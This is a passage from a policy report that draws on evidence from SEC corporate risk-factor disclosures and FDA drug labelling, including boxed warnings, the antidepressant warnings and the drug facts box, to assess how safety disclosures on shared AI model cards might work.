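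Ben-Shahar and Schneider do not think clearer writing would solve the problem, because people must divide their attention among all the disclosures they receive, and many would rather not study a decision in detail. Lawmakers keep adding disclosures because they cost the government little and few people oppose them. As a result, lawmakers may neglect more effective rules.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil gave a more hopeful account in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They accept that many disclosure policies fail, but argue that what they call targeted transparency can succeed. Such a policy requires the disclosure of standardised facts about a specific problem when people are making a choice. It works only if readers can use the facts in their ordinary routines, and sellers notice and respond to the change in readers' behaviour. The usual example is a hygiene grade in a restaurant window,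 which customers can read before sitting down.

Evidence from other markets partly supports both sides. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones. Public report cards on healthcare providers influenced patients' choices, but also led some providers to select lower-risk patients. Uploaders could similarly improve a published safety score by training a model on the test questions.

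Erlei and colleagues also ran an experiment with 330 people, who judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. One group saw a label showing each system's accuracy on an outside test. All the good systems scored high on that test, but so did a third of the bad ones.

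Even this imperfect label helped participants avoid bad systems and earn more than people who saw only the systems' names. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, though it shrank when nine of the ten systems were bad. Another group received enough information to identify the good system with certainty, yet handed over only about 58% of their decisions. These results support using a short, comparable fact rather than a long card. However, the label showed accuracy, and people may respond differently to a safety score if the harm would fall on others.

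A short list of required facts also limits what sellers can leave out. Milgrom found that a seller will report the most favourable facts when the buyer can take in only a few, and a rule that specifies which facts to report removes that choice.

Developers may make better use of disclosures than the patients and borrowers in most of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's examples. Someone who builds a product on an open model can understand a failure rate, rerun the test and add a filter. One careful developer can thus protect thousands of people who never see the card. In Rao's study, better risk reports significantly improved the reasoning of developers but not of media professionals.

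This advantage has limits. In a study by Crisan and colleagues, almost half of the analysts misunderstood an ordinary model card, although they used models at work. Developers also have many models to choose from and limited time to assess each one. Even a developer who understands a bad safety result may deploy the model if it is cheap and works well, because it may harm people other than the developer and the paying customer.

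## Studies of the risk warnings in US company reports

Since 2005, most companies listed in the United States have had to describe their main risks every year, and shareholders can sue those that leave out something important. Theory predicts that companies will respond to such a rule with a lot of generic text, and they have. But the warnings also contain real information, since companies that face more risk write more about it and investors react to new information in the warnings. The warnings have become longer and more repetitive, and a 2020 revision of the rule meant to shorten them had little success.

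### What the rule requires

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, used to require a list of risk factors only when a company offered new shares or bonds. In 2005 it added a risk factor section, Item 1A, to the annual report (Form 10-K). Quarterly reports must describe any material changes to these risk factors since the last annual report. Smaller companies are exempt. A company does not have to estimate how likely a risk is or what it would cost.

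In a February 2026 speech, published as *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, SEC chair Paul Atkins recalled voting for the 2005 rule. He and his colleagues had expected the risk section to be two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". It is now, on average, one of the longest sections in the annual report.

The SEC revised the requirements, known as Item 105 of Regulation S-K, in August 2020. The law firm Jones Day (2020) set out the old and new versions:

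| | Before the revision | Since the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to include | The "most significant" factors that make an investment speculative or risky | The "material" factors, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important |
| Risks that could apply to any company | Discouraged | Still discouraged; any that remain go at the end, under "General Risk Factors" |
| Organisation | Logical order, plain English, a subheading for each risk | The same, with related risks grouped under headings |
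| Length | "Concise" | If the section exceeds 15 pages, a summary of at most two pages near the front |

Neither version forbids generic risks or limits the length. A company that exceeds 15 pages only has to write two more.

### How legal protection shapes the wording

Warnings can protect a company from lawsuits, which gives its lawyers a reason to add them whether or not they inform investors. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong. A company can qualify by labelling a forecast as forward-looking and adding "meaningful cautionary statements" that identify important factors that could make the results differ materially. Courts had already developed a similar defence, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. The Act's protection does not cover statements about the past or present.

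Congress wrote in its report on the act that boilerplate warnings would not suffice, so in principle a company gains from warnings that are specific as well as numerous. But nobody knows in advance which risk will lead to a lawsuit, so companies still have the incentive Grossman described in 1981 to list everything.

Vague warnings can also be used against a company. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes a lawsuit in which shareholders accused Credit Suisse of concealing its exposure to mortgage-backed securities. Their complaint drew heavily on an SEC letter that had criticised the bank's annual report, including its risk factors. Credit Suisse settled for $70 million in 2011, though the settlement does not show how much the risk factors mattered.

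Courts disagree about warnings that present an existing problem as only a possibility. In February 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against the toy company Funko, whose shareholders had objected to its warnings about managing inventory in the future. *Forward-Looking Statements* (2026), a post on a website for corporate lawyers, reports that the court refused to extend the 1995 act's protection to a "hypothetical risk factor". Another appeals court has held that risk warnings imply nothing about the present. The same ambiguity arises on a model card if an uploader writes that a model "may generate harmful content" after seeing it do so in a test.

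### Evidence that the warnings carry information

Researchers cannot cleanly measure the effect of the 2005 rule because they have no good comparison group. The rule applied to all large companies at about the same time, and the exempt companies were much smaller. In most studies, researchers instead test whether a company's warnings match its risks and whether investors respond to them.

Campbell and colleagues did both, using counts of risk-related words. They first compared each company's risk factors with measures of its risk from before publication. Riskier companies wrote more, and when the earlier measures pointed to a particular kind of risk, such as financial, tax or legal risk, the company devoted more of the section to it. Neither pattern would have appeared if every company had pasted in the same list.

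They then estimated how much each company could have been expected to write and looked at what happened when it wrote more than that:

- The share price fell relative to the market around the filing date, even after adjustment for other information in the report.
- The shares later became more volatile and moved more strongly with the market as a whole, which suggests that investors considered the company riskier.
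- With that added risk taken into account, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. The gap tends to be wide when some traders know more than others, so the text had probably spread knowledge more evenly.

These results show that the section has some value, but they are averages, so they are little help in judging any one warning. Ten vague paragraphs on lawsuits can still reveal that a company faces a lot of legal risk. Campbell and colleagues quote a 2009 report in which the gun maker Remington warned of "weather and other Acts of God" and of risks not yet known to it. They conclude that the disclosures are informative even though "flawed", and that more company-specific text could make them more useful.

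In *Textual Risk Disclosures and Investors' Risk Perceptions* (2013), Kravet and Muslu counted sentences about risk in whole annual reports from before and after the rule. When a company added such sentences, its shares became more volatile, trading increased, and analysts' revised forecasts differed more from one another. The link was weaker for changes that set a company apart from others in its industry. Kravet and Muslu took this as some support for critics who call company-level warnings boilerplate. Investors may have learned more from a whole industry starting to write about a risk than from the details in one report.

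Lenders seem to have benefited as well. Chiu et al. (2017), in *The Effect of Risk Factor Disclosures*, found that the price of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a company's failure to repay, fell significantly once risk factors became available. This can happen while shareholders see more risk, because a lender who knows little about a borrower charges extra for the uncertainty, and even bad news can reduce that extra charge. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* likewise found that when companies changed individual risk factors more, investors paid less for protection against uncertain volatility. Comparing individual warnings revealed information that overall word counts had missed.

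### Measuring specificity

Word counts cannot distinguish a precise warning from a long one. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Hope, Hu and Lu therefore measured how often companies mention particular things. Their software finds seven kinds of expression: names of people, organisations and places, amounts of money, percentages, dates and times. The measure is

Specificity = number of such expressions / number of words in the section

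Share prices moved more in response to annual reports with more specific risk factors, and analysts were better able to assess those companies' underlying risk. The specificity measure therefore captures something readers use, at least on average and when the writers did not know their text would be scored this way.

It works less well on single sentences from a model card. The table applies it to four sentences with invented facts. The first is the generic example from the first section, and the third is the specific example.

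| Sentence | Expressions counted | Words | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This model may generate harmful content." | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| "In March 2026 this model fulfilled 29% of requests for malicious code, and its base model 4.5%." | 3 | 17 | 0.18 |
| "Of 200 requests for malicious code, this model fulfilled 58; its base model fulfilled 9." | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| "In March 2026 Acme Labs of Berlin warned that this model may generate harmful content." | 3 | 15 | 0.20 |

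The measure separates the first two sentences as it should. The third gives the same test result as the second, plus the number of requests, but scores zero because the software does not count plain numbers. Adding plain numbers to the list would fix this. The last sentence is a harder problem because it scores highest for naming a company, a city and a date, although it contains no more information about the model's behaviour than the first.

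Researchers could still use an adapted version to compare thousands of cards. But if a platform ranked or rejected cards by their score, uploaders would soon learn to add names and dates. A person, or a language model with good instructions, would have to check whether the numbers describe something the uploaded model did.

### Longer and more repetitive text

*The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) covers whole annual reports from 1996 to 2013. The median report roughly doubled in length, from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. Reports shared more stock phrases with other companies' reports, and repeated more text from the year before and from elsewhere in the same document. They also became less specific and harder to read.

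The researchers used software to sort the text into 150 topics. Risk factors, internal controls, and the valuation of assets at market prices accounted for nearly all of the growth. New requirements from the SEC and the accounting standards board explained most of this growth. The same three topics also contributed much to the increase in repetition.

A later study of 50 companies, the five largest in each of ten industries, also found their risk factors vague and repetitive, so the problem is not confined to small companies that cannot afford good lawyers. The Investor Responsibility Research Center Institute, which commissioned research for investors, published the study, and Help Net Security's *The corporate risk factor disclosure landscape* summarises it.

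Investors' reactions seem to have weakened over the same period. Most of the favourable studies used data from before the 2008 financial crisis. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang, in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (2019), compared market reactions before and after the crisis and found that risk factors had become less informative.

This need not mean that the text had become less accurate. Investors react to news, and a warning that was news in 2006 is familiar by 2012, even if it is still true. A company that repeats its own precise warning every year tells regular readers nothing new but still informs new ones, and most people who open a model card are new readers. The only repetition that matters much for model cards is boilerplate shared by every company, because it helps neither group.

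### Voluntary and required warnings

Before 2005, some companies published risk factors voluntarily because the 1995 act rewarded doing so. In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2016) compared the periods before and after 2005. They estimated how likely shareholders were to sue each company, then examined how many risks the company described, how much it updated the wording and how readable the text was.

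While disclosure was voluntary, companies with a high risk of lawsuits listed more risks, revised the text more from year to year and wrote more readably than companies with a low risk of lawsuits. After the SEC made risk warnings compulsory, the companies with a low risk of lawsuits improved and the gap narrowed. The high-risk companies' text had also been more informative about their actual risk before the mandate, but this advantage disappeared afterward.

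So the mandate improved the worst disclosures, while companies that feared being sued were already making decent ones. People who upload community models resemble the companies that had little to fear, and most have even less. The study therefore offers some support for requiring disclosure from publishers who would not otherwise bother. However, the companies that improved answered to a regulator that could punish them.

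### Changes in wording that investors miss

One advantage of repetition is that a reader who compares this year's text with last year's can easily see any change. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen compared US companies' annual and quarterly reports in this way for 1995 to 2014. Companies that changed their wording a lot tended to do worse afterwards, with lower profits and more bankruptcies. Changes in the risk factor section were especially informative.

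An investor who bought shares in companies whose report text had barely changed, and bet against those whose text had changed a lot, would have earned up to 1.88% a month (over 22% a year) more than the strategy's risks would explain. The profit was possible because few investors had compared the documents, so share prices did not react when the reports were published.

*The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found a faster response. Companies that updated their risk factors in a quarterly report had significantly lower share returns around the filing date than companies that did not. Presentation may explain the difference between the two findings. A quarterly report has a place for changes to the risk factors, so readers see at once that something is new. In an annual report, a new sentence may be on page 20, between paragraphs that have been there for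 years.

For a derivative model, the equivalent would be a short statement of how its behaviour differs from the base model's. Users who have to compare two full cards to find the difference will probably miss it, as professional investors did in company reports.

### Whether regulators' letters help

SEC staff read companies' reports and write to them about deficiencies, and the agency later publishes the letters. In *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018) studied companies that had not received a letter about their risk factors. These companies changed their risk-factor disclosures more the following year if the SEC had written to the industry leader, a close rival or many others in the industry about theirs. The new text was also more specific to the company.

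A regulator that reads only some of the documents can therefore influence the rest. Hugging Face could not review two million cards by hand, but comments on the best-known developers' cards might influence other developers' cards too. The effect among companies depends on lawyers who follow the SEC's letters to competitors and fear receiving one. Hobbyists have no such lawyers and would have to hear about the comments some other way.

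The evidence on cybersecurity is less encouraging. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) review studies that found companies wrote more about cyber risks after the SEC issued guidance, but they note a continuing debate about whether the warnings also improved. In 2023 the SEC adopted more detailed rules that require companies to describe how they manage cyber risks and who is responsible.

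### After the 2020 revision

The 15-page threshold did not make reports much shorter. Atkins says some companies may have cut their risk factors to stay below it, but many more kept the long version and put a summary in front. He cites an analysis by the accounting firm Deloitte and the University of Southern California that found the risk factor section grew longer at many large companies after the change. This is unsurprising, because adding a two-page summary costs far less than defending a lawsuit over a deleted warning.

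There appears to be no equally direct evidence on whether the text has become more specific since 2020. The new heading for general risks could at least help readers skip them, if companies use it.

The SEC may make more changes. In January 2026, Atkins invited comments on all of the SEC's rules for the descriptive parts of company reports, in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*. In his February speech, he suggested two ways to reduce generic risk factors. First, the SEC or the company could publish a separate list of risks that affect almost everyone, such as natural disasters, and the annual report could refer to it. Second, the SEC could rule that leaving out the effects of widely publicised events that are likely to affect most companies does not count as a material omission. The first idea would mostly move the warnings elsewhere, while the second would remove the legal reason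 for including them.

In May 2026 the SEC went further and proposed letting all but the largest companies leave risk factors out of their annual and quarterly reports. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, estimates that about 81% of US companies would qualify for the lighter rules. Many might keep publishing risk factors, since they would still need cautionary statements to protect their forecasts. The proposal was still pending in late October. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), a separate plan from November, does not list Item 105 among the rules it would amend.

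### AI as a new risk factor

Companies have begun to develop generic warnings about a new subject, AI. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US companies for terms such as "machine learning". They found that the share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. In 2024, 20% of the large companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed three or more AI-related risks, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (2024).

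About 26% of all companies in the larger study mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. Some probably copied a fashionable warning, but others had good reason to include one, since scammers can use AI against a company that never uses it.

The researchers also read 444 sentences from 50 companies and found broad boilerplate in every group, including the biggest technology firms. Meta, for instance, warned that "there can be no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products". The IT services company Cognizant was more concrete, writing that testing AI applications for security, accuracy and bias is complex and costly and could reduce its profit margins, though the sentence included no figures. The study did not measure how common boilerplate was.

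Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, did so for the United Kingdom, where companies must also describe their principal risks. They had a language model rate passages about AI in 9,821 annual reports on a three-level scale:

- Boilerplate could appear unchanged in almost any report, such as a statement that AI is evolving fast and may affect the business.
- A moderate passage names an area of risk, such as the cost of complying with AI regulation, but gives no mechanism or remedy.
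- A substantive passage explains how the harm would arise and gives concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Their example is a company that has set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a stated date.

| Year of publication | Reports that mention AI as a risk | Reports rated substantive on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
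| 2023 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 41.2% | 4.3% |

Only about one in ten of the 2025 reports that mentioned AI risk received the top rating, while 78.5% were rated moderate and about 11% were pure boilerplate. On a model card, a moderate warning would be "this model may write malicious code". A reader would learn from it what to test for, but not what the publisher found.

The 4.3% figure probably understates the share of reports that contain any substantive passage. Each report received the rating that most of its passages had, so a report with one substantive passage and three moderate ones was rated moderate. Jaworski and Sutton also caution that the line between moderate and substantive is subjective.

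Precise warnings have increased along with vague ones. Since 2023, about 10% of the reports that mention AI risk have discussed it substantively. As more reports mentioned it, the number of substantive ones rose from about 23 to 67 in two years. On Hugging Face, by contrast, the share of risk sections with real content fell sharply between 2022 and 2024 as blank templates spread.

Company size and supervision seem to affect whether reports mention AI risk. In 2025, 57.8% of reports from the London Stock Exchange's main market did so, compared with 6.4% from AIM, its market for smaller companies. The legal duty to describe principal risks applies to British companies on both markets, but AIM companies face lighter rules on governance and listing. They may also use less AI, although 30.4% of their reports described using it.

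Almost no company wrote about harm that had already happened. Jaworski and Sutton checked every passage that their software had labelled as an account of a past incident, and found real incidents caused by AI in only four of the 9,821 reports. Annual reports discuss possible harm far more readily than past harm, and a rule that asks uploaders for "risks" could also produce few accounts of past incidents.

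### What does not carry over to model cards

A listed company writes its risk factors for readers who can punish it. US law requires the SEC to review each listed company at least once every three years. In the 2024 fiscal year, the agency brought 583 enforcement actions and obtained $8.2 billion in financial remedies for securities violations of all kinds. Auditors do not verify the risk factors, but they check whether anything in the annual report contradicts the accounts. Shareholders can sue together and cite a fall in the share price as their loss.

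An individual who shares a model faces few of these pressures. Someone harmed by a product built on the model may never have seen the card and may not know which model was involved. Companies write a lot of generic text even under close supervision, so a similar duty on uploaders, with little enforcement, would probably produce even more.

Researchers would also find it harder to show whether warnings in model cards are useful. They can use share prices to test whether a company's warning told investors anything new, but for free models they have only download counts, which are much harder to interpret.

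The largest difference between company reports and model cards is how much their writers know about the risks. Managers deal with their company's debts, suppliers and lawsuits every day, so the SEC can ask for material risks without ordering new tests. Many uploaders have never tested their models, so the same request would get little information from them.

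## Studies of drug labels and warnings

Unlike people who upload models, drug companies must by US law run clinical trials before they sell a new medicine, so the evidence exists before anyone writes the label. Doctors have responded to some warnings by prescribing less, but they often cut prescriptions for patients the warning did not cover. In randomised trials, readers understood a drug much better when they saw a few numbers for it beside the corresponding numbers for a placebo or another treatment.

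### How a US drug label is made

The label of a prescription drug is a long document written for doctors, not the sticker on the bottle. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes how a label is written and approved. The company must first show, in an adequate and well-controlled trial, that patients who took the drug did better than a control group by a statistically significant margin. It then drafts the label from templates set by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. FDA staff check the draft, ask for changes and approve the final text.

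Every label has the same 17 sections in the same order, so a doctor who has read one knows where to look in the next. The trial results are in section 14. Harms appear in three main places. *Study of serious adverse drug reactions using FDA-approved drug labeling and MedDRA* (Wu, Ingle and colleagues, 2019) lists these places in order of decreasing severity: the boxed warning, the warnings and precautions, and the adverse reactions. Since 2006, the labels of newer drugs have also opened with about half a page of highlights covering the boxed warning, recent changes, approved uses, doses and main risks.

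A boxed warning, printed inside a black border, is the most prominent safety warning on a drug's label. The FDA introduced it in 1979 for risks such as life-threatening reactions, and for harms that doctors can prevent by using the drug properly. In *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings*, Bindel and Seifert (2026) counted 626 drugs with boxed warnings, in 250 drug classes. The average boxed warning covers 1.6 kinds of harm.

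Labels change after a drug goes on sale because rare side effects may appear only when many more people take it. A company can add a stronger warning while the FDA is still reviewing the change, and since 2007 the FDA has been able to order one. On 9 November 2026, the FDA required new safety text for GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, because they may raise the risk of a rare eye condition.

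Companies have to run trials, but the law has never required a drug to work better than existing treatments or to have any minimum effect. According to Wang and colleagues, the share of approvals based on at least two main trials fell from over 80% in 1995–1997 to about 50% in 2015–2017, while the share based only on trials without a comparison group rose from about 4% to 17%.

Labels also omit much of what the FDA knows. The labels of new cancer drugs mentioned fewer than half of the uncertainties that the agency's reviewers considered important to the approval. The reviewers' assessments are public, but a typical one has hundreds of pages of technical text. Surveys suggest that doctors often assume the evidence behind an approval is stronger than it is. An approved model card that left out the limits of the testing could give users the same false confidence.

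### Generic drugs and derivative models

Under the 1984 Hatch-Waxman Act, a company that copies an existing drug does not have to repeat the original trials. It must show that its version has the same active ingredient, strength and form, and that about the same amount reaches the bloodstream at about the same speed. In the usual test, volunteers take both versions. The copy passes if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of its blood levels to the original's lies between 80% and 125%.

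A generic drug must carry the same label as the brand-name drug, apart from details such as the maker's name and any uses still under patent. The generic's maker has no large safety trials of its own, and the brand's evidence applies because the two drugs are equivalent. Different warnings would also make doctors think one version was safer.

A derivative model resembles a generic drug if it behaves like the original. A model converted to another file format meets this condition. A compressed copy might also qualify, but its maker would need to run the same safety test on both versions and show that the results differ by less than a margin chosen in advance. Until then, readers can only guess whether the original's safety scores apply to the copy.

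A fine-tuned model is closer to an approved drug with a change, such as a new dose or a new way of taking it. The FDA lets the maker rely on existing studies for what stayed the same, but asks for new studies of what changed. A merged model resembles a pill that combines two drugs, which also needs its own evidence.

The comparison is limited because nobody has an equivalence test for models as good as the one for drugs. The same molecule at the same concentration in the blood should have the same effects, so one measurement can replace tests for hundreds of possible outcomes. No single score does this for a language model, since two safety tests of the same model can lead to opposite conclusions.

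Requiring identical text also makes warnings harder to update. In 2011, the US Supreme Court ruled that patients could not sue generic makers under state law for inadequate warnings, because federal law did not let those companies strengthen the label on their own. The FDA proposed letting them do so in 2013 but dropped the plan in 2018. A rule for model sharing sites could avoid this problem by requiring the publisher of a close copy to link to the original card, while letting the publisher report faults found in the copy.

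### Long lists of side effects

Duke, Friedlin and Ryan (2011), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling*, used software to count the side effects in 5,602 US labels. The average label listed about 70, and one listed 525. Labels for commonly prescribed drugs averaged around 100. The more people take a drug, the more symptoms doctors report among them, and fear of lawsuits encourages companies to include everything, as it does in their reports to investors.

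Duke and colleagues measured the length of the lists, not their effect on readers, so the study is not evidence that long lists cause doctors to miss serious risks. The order of the sections may help, since a doctor can read the boxed warning without going through 70 side effects. But many side effects, such as nausea, headache and dizziness, are on so many labels that they do little to distinguish one drug from another unless the label also gives their frequency.

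Patients often don't get that information. US pharmacies hand out FDA-approved Medication Guides with certain drugs. Wang and colleagues cite the guide for the antipsychotic aripiprazole, which lists nausea, vomiting, constipation, headache, dizziness, anxiety and insomnia as side effects. Readers cannot tell from the guide whether each side effect occurs in most patients or in fewer than one in a hundred, or how much the drug is likely to help.

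### Whether warnings change prescribing

Dusetzina, Higashi and Dorsey (2012) reviewed studies of what happened after the FDA warned about a drug. They found 49 US studies from 1990 to 2010, which covered 16 classes of drugs. Some warnings had immediate and strong effects, but many had a delayed effect or none. Dusetzina (2011), in *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors*, broke the results down by what the FDA had asked doctors to do:

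| The FDA's advice | What happened |
|---|---|
| Monitor patients more closely or run laboratory tests | No large or lasting change, and repeating the advice added little |
| Avoid prescribing two particular drugs together | Gradual decline, usually after more than a year or repeated warnings |
| Avoid the drug in a particular group of patients | Use fell in that group, but also among other patients |
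| Take care in general | Very different responses, depending on the context |

Doctors were more likely to change what they prescribed to new patients than to those already taking a drug. They also stopped prescribing a drug sooner when an alternative was available, and responded more to specific or repeated warnings. Most doctors and patients did not know the exact recommendations.

Doctors followed the advice to monitor patients least often, perhaps because it created extra work at every visit. Many model cards contain similar advice for developers to assess the risks themselves. Doctors rarely followed such advice despite their professional duty to their patients, so hobbyists are unlikely to do better.

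A Scottish study, *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing*, supports the finding about specific warnings. It compared warnings from 2004 and 2009 about giving antipsychotics to older people with dementia. Prescribing fell after both, but the evidence of an effect was much stronger for the first. The researchers link this to differences in how regulators designed and distributed the warnings, and note that earlier research also found a larger effect when a warning clearly specified what prescribers should do.

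Many studies in this field probably overestimate the effect of warnings. A simple comparison of prescribing before and after a warning ignores changes that were already under way. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, a study of a warning about a bladder drug, notes that research with stronger designs tends to find smaller or mixed effects.

### The antidepressant warnings

About a third of the studies in the 2012 review concerned antidepressants. The FDA warned in several advisories in 2003 and 2004 that children and adolescents who took them had a higher risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. In October 2004 it required a boxed warning on every antidepressant, and in May 2007 it extended the warning to young adults.

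The evidence came from trials in which about 4% of young patients on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. The original boxed warning included all three facts, so it was more precise than almost any warning on a model card. Most people heard about the warning from the news, which often left out the numbers. One *New York Times* headline read "FDA links drugs to being suicidal".

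*Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) used an interrupted time series to study the effects. This method uses the trend before an event to project what would have happened without it, then compares the projection with what happened. It is useful when a warning reaches everyone at once, leaving no untreated group for a difference-in-differences comparison.

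The researchers had insurance records from 11 health plans in 12 states. For each quarter from 2000 to 2010, they calculated the share of members who received an antidepressant. They left out the five quarters from late 2003 to the end of 2004, when the FDA was issuing its advisories and news coverage was heaviest. Apart from adjustments for the seasons and for links between neighbouring quarters, their model has this form:

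Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Wₜ + β₃Wₜsₜ + β₄Wₜsₜ²

Yₜ is the share of members who received an antidepressant in quarter t. Wₜ is 0 before the warnings and 1 after them, and sₜ is the number of quarters since they took effect.

- β₀ and β₁ are the starting level and the slope of the earlier trend. Extended forward, they give the projection.
- β₂ is the sudden jump or drop after the warnings.
- β₃ and β₄ describe how the trend changed from then on. The squared term lets it curve, for example if prescribing falls and then recovers.

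The estimated effect in any later quarter is β₂ + β₃sₜ + β₄sₜ², which is the gap between the fitted curve and the projection. Lu and colleagues reported it for the last quarter of 2006:

| Age group | Members | Change in antidepressant use | In percentage points | Change in poisonings by psychiatric drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | 1.1 million | −31.0% | −0.70 | +21.7% |
| 18–29 | 1.4 million | −24.3% | −1.22 | +33.7% |
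| 30–64 | 5 million | −14.5% | −1.62 | +5.2% (not significant) |

At that time the boxed warning applied only to children and adolescents, so the drops in the other two groups were unintended. Multiplying the percentage-point drops by the number of members gives about 7,700 fewer adolescents and about 98,000 fewer adults of all ages on antidepressants in that quarter. If the projections are right, roughly 13 adults went without a drug for every adolescent who did.

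The projections could be wrong because they extend a rising trend more than three years beyond the last quarter used to estimate it. If growth in prescribing would have slowed anyway, the estimates are too large. The control group was adults aged 30 to 64, whom the warnings did not concern, but use fell among them too. The warnings may have affected everyone, or something else may have reduced prescribing in all age groups.

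The effect may not have lasted either. *Duty to Warn* (2020), a review that defends the boxed warning, cites a study in which antidepressant use among young people returned to its earlier level within five years. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* reports that changes in use in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom coincided with news coverage of similar warnings but were temporary. Use of the main type of antidepressant doubled there between 2000 and 2010.

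### The dispute over harm

Lu and colleagues treated the rise in poisonings as a sign of more suicide attempts, and suggested that untreated depression among young people was the cause. The increase was about 77 poisonings among 2.5 million adolescents and young adults. Suicides did not change in any age group, though they are so rare that a small change would be hard to detect.

The argument depends on how well poisonings by psychiatric drugs represent suicide attempts. Lu and colleagues cite a validation study in which about 80% of such poisonings were suicide attempts, but the measure captured only 38% of all attempts. The psychiatrist Mark Olfson, quoted in PsychiatryOnline (2014), objected that most attempts by young people do not involve these drugs and that most poisonings by these drugs are not attempts. He suggested that growing misuse of stimulants could explain the rise.

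Another result in the paper weakens the case. The researchers found that poisonings by drugs of every kind rose 13.9% among adolescents but did not change among young adults, who had the largest rise on the narrower measure.

Later reviews disagree about the warning's effects. In *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* (2020), Whitely, Raven and Jureidini argue that opponents of the warning cited several population studies misleadingly. *Duty to Warn* describes evidence that doctors became more careful and that young people with newly diagnosed depression were more likely to receive psychotherapy, whereas earlier studies cited by Lu and colleagues had found no such increase. In *Intended and Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), Soumerai and colleagues reviewed the studies with stronger designs and concluded that less treatment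 for depression had been followed by more poisonings and suicides among young people. Soumerai and Lu worked on both the 2014 study and the 2024 review.

The fall in prescribing is much better established than any effect on suicidal behaviour, good or bad. A warning can clearly change what people do even if no one can tell, 20 years later, whether it made them safer.

### The drug facts box

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two doctors who studied how people understand medical evidence, proposed a one-page table called the drug facts box. It lists what the drug is for and how often each benefit and side effect occurred in people who took the drug and in those who took a placebo or another drug.

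*Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (2009), by Gilbert Welch and colleagues, reports two randomised trials with about 450 adults in total. All participants saw advertisements for two drugs, with the usual small-print summary of risks in the control groups and a facts box in its place in the other groups.

The first trial was on two heartburn drugs, one of which worked much better. Of the people who saw the boxes, 70% recognised this, compared with 8% of the control group. When asked which drug they would take if both were free, 68% chose the better one, compared with 31%. In the second trial, on drugs that prevent heart disease and strokes, 72% correctly stated how much a statin reduced the risk, compared with 9%. Most of the control group overestimated the benefit, and 65% did so by a factor of ten or more.

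These differences are very large, but the comparison favoured the box because the usual summary did not contain the same numbers. *Risk communication in tables versus text* (2020) removed this advantage by giving 2,305 people in the United Kingdom the same facts either in a table or in ordinary text. Those who saw the table scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on understanding, a moderate effect. Six weeks later they remembered only slightly more, and the two groups did not differ in the treatment they would choose. So most of the gain in the 2009 trials probably came from the numbers rather than the table.

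Symptom rates among people who did not take the drug are important because patients often have symptoms that the drug did not cause. If 10% of people on a drug get headaches and 9% of people on a placebo do too, the drug causes few of the headaches. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* (2018) tested leaflets that included versions of the facts box and found that they helped readers judge whether a drug had caused a symptom. Similarly, readers need the base model's safety score beside a fine-tuned model's score to judge how much fine-tuning changed it.

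The FDA has not adopted the box. Its advisory committee on risk communication recommended the format in 2009, and the 2010 health care reform law required the government to consider it. In 2011, officials said they needed at least three more years to decide. The evidence was limited at the time and remained so. A German guideline group found only two small trials and made no clear recommendation, according to *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* (2023). In 2026, Wang and colleagues, including Woloshin, were still urging regulators to show benefits and harms side by side.

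Someone also has to choose a few outcomes for the box from a large set of trial results, and a company whose drug looks bad as a result has reason to object. No one has to make that choice for a long label, which includes everything.

### The proposed one-page leaflet

Under the FDA's 2023 *Medication Guides* proposal, pharmacies would give patients a one-page leaflet with a standard format and agency-approved content for every prescription drug used outside hospital. The FDA could waive requirements that were unnecessary or impractical for a particular drug. Unlike the facts box, the leaflet would not have to include any information about benefits or numbers for risks.

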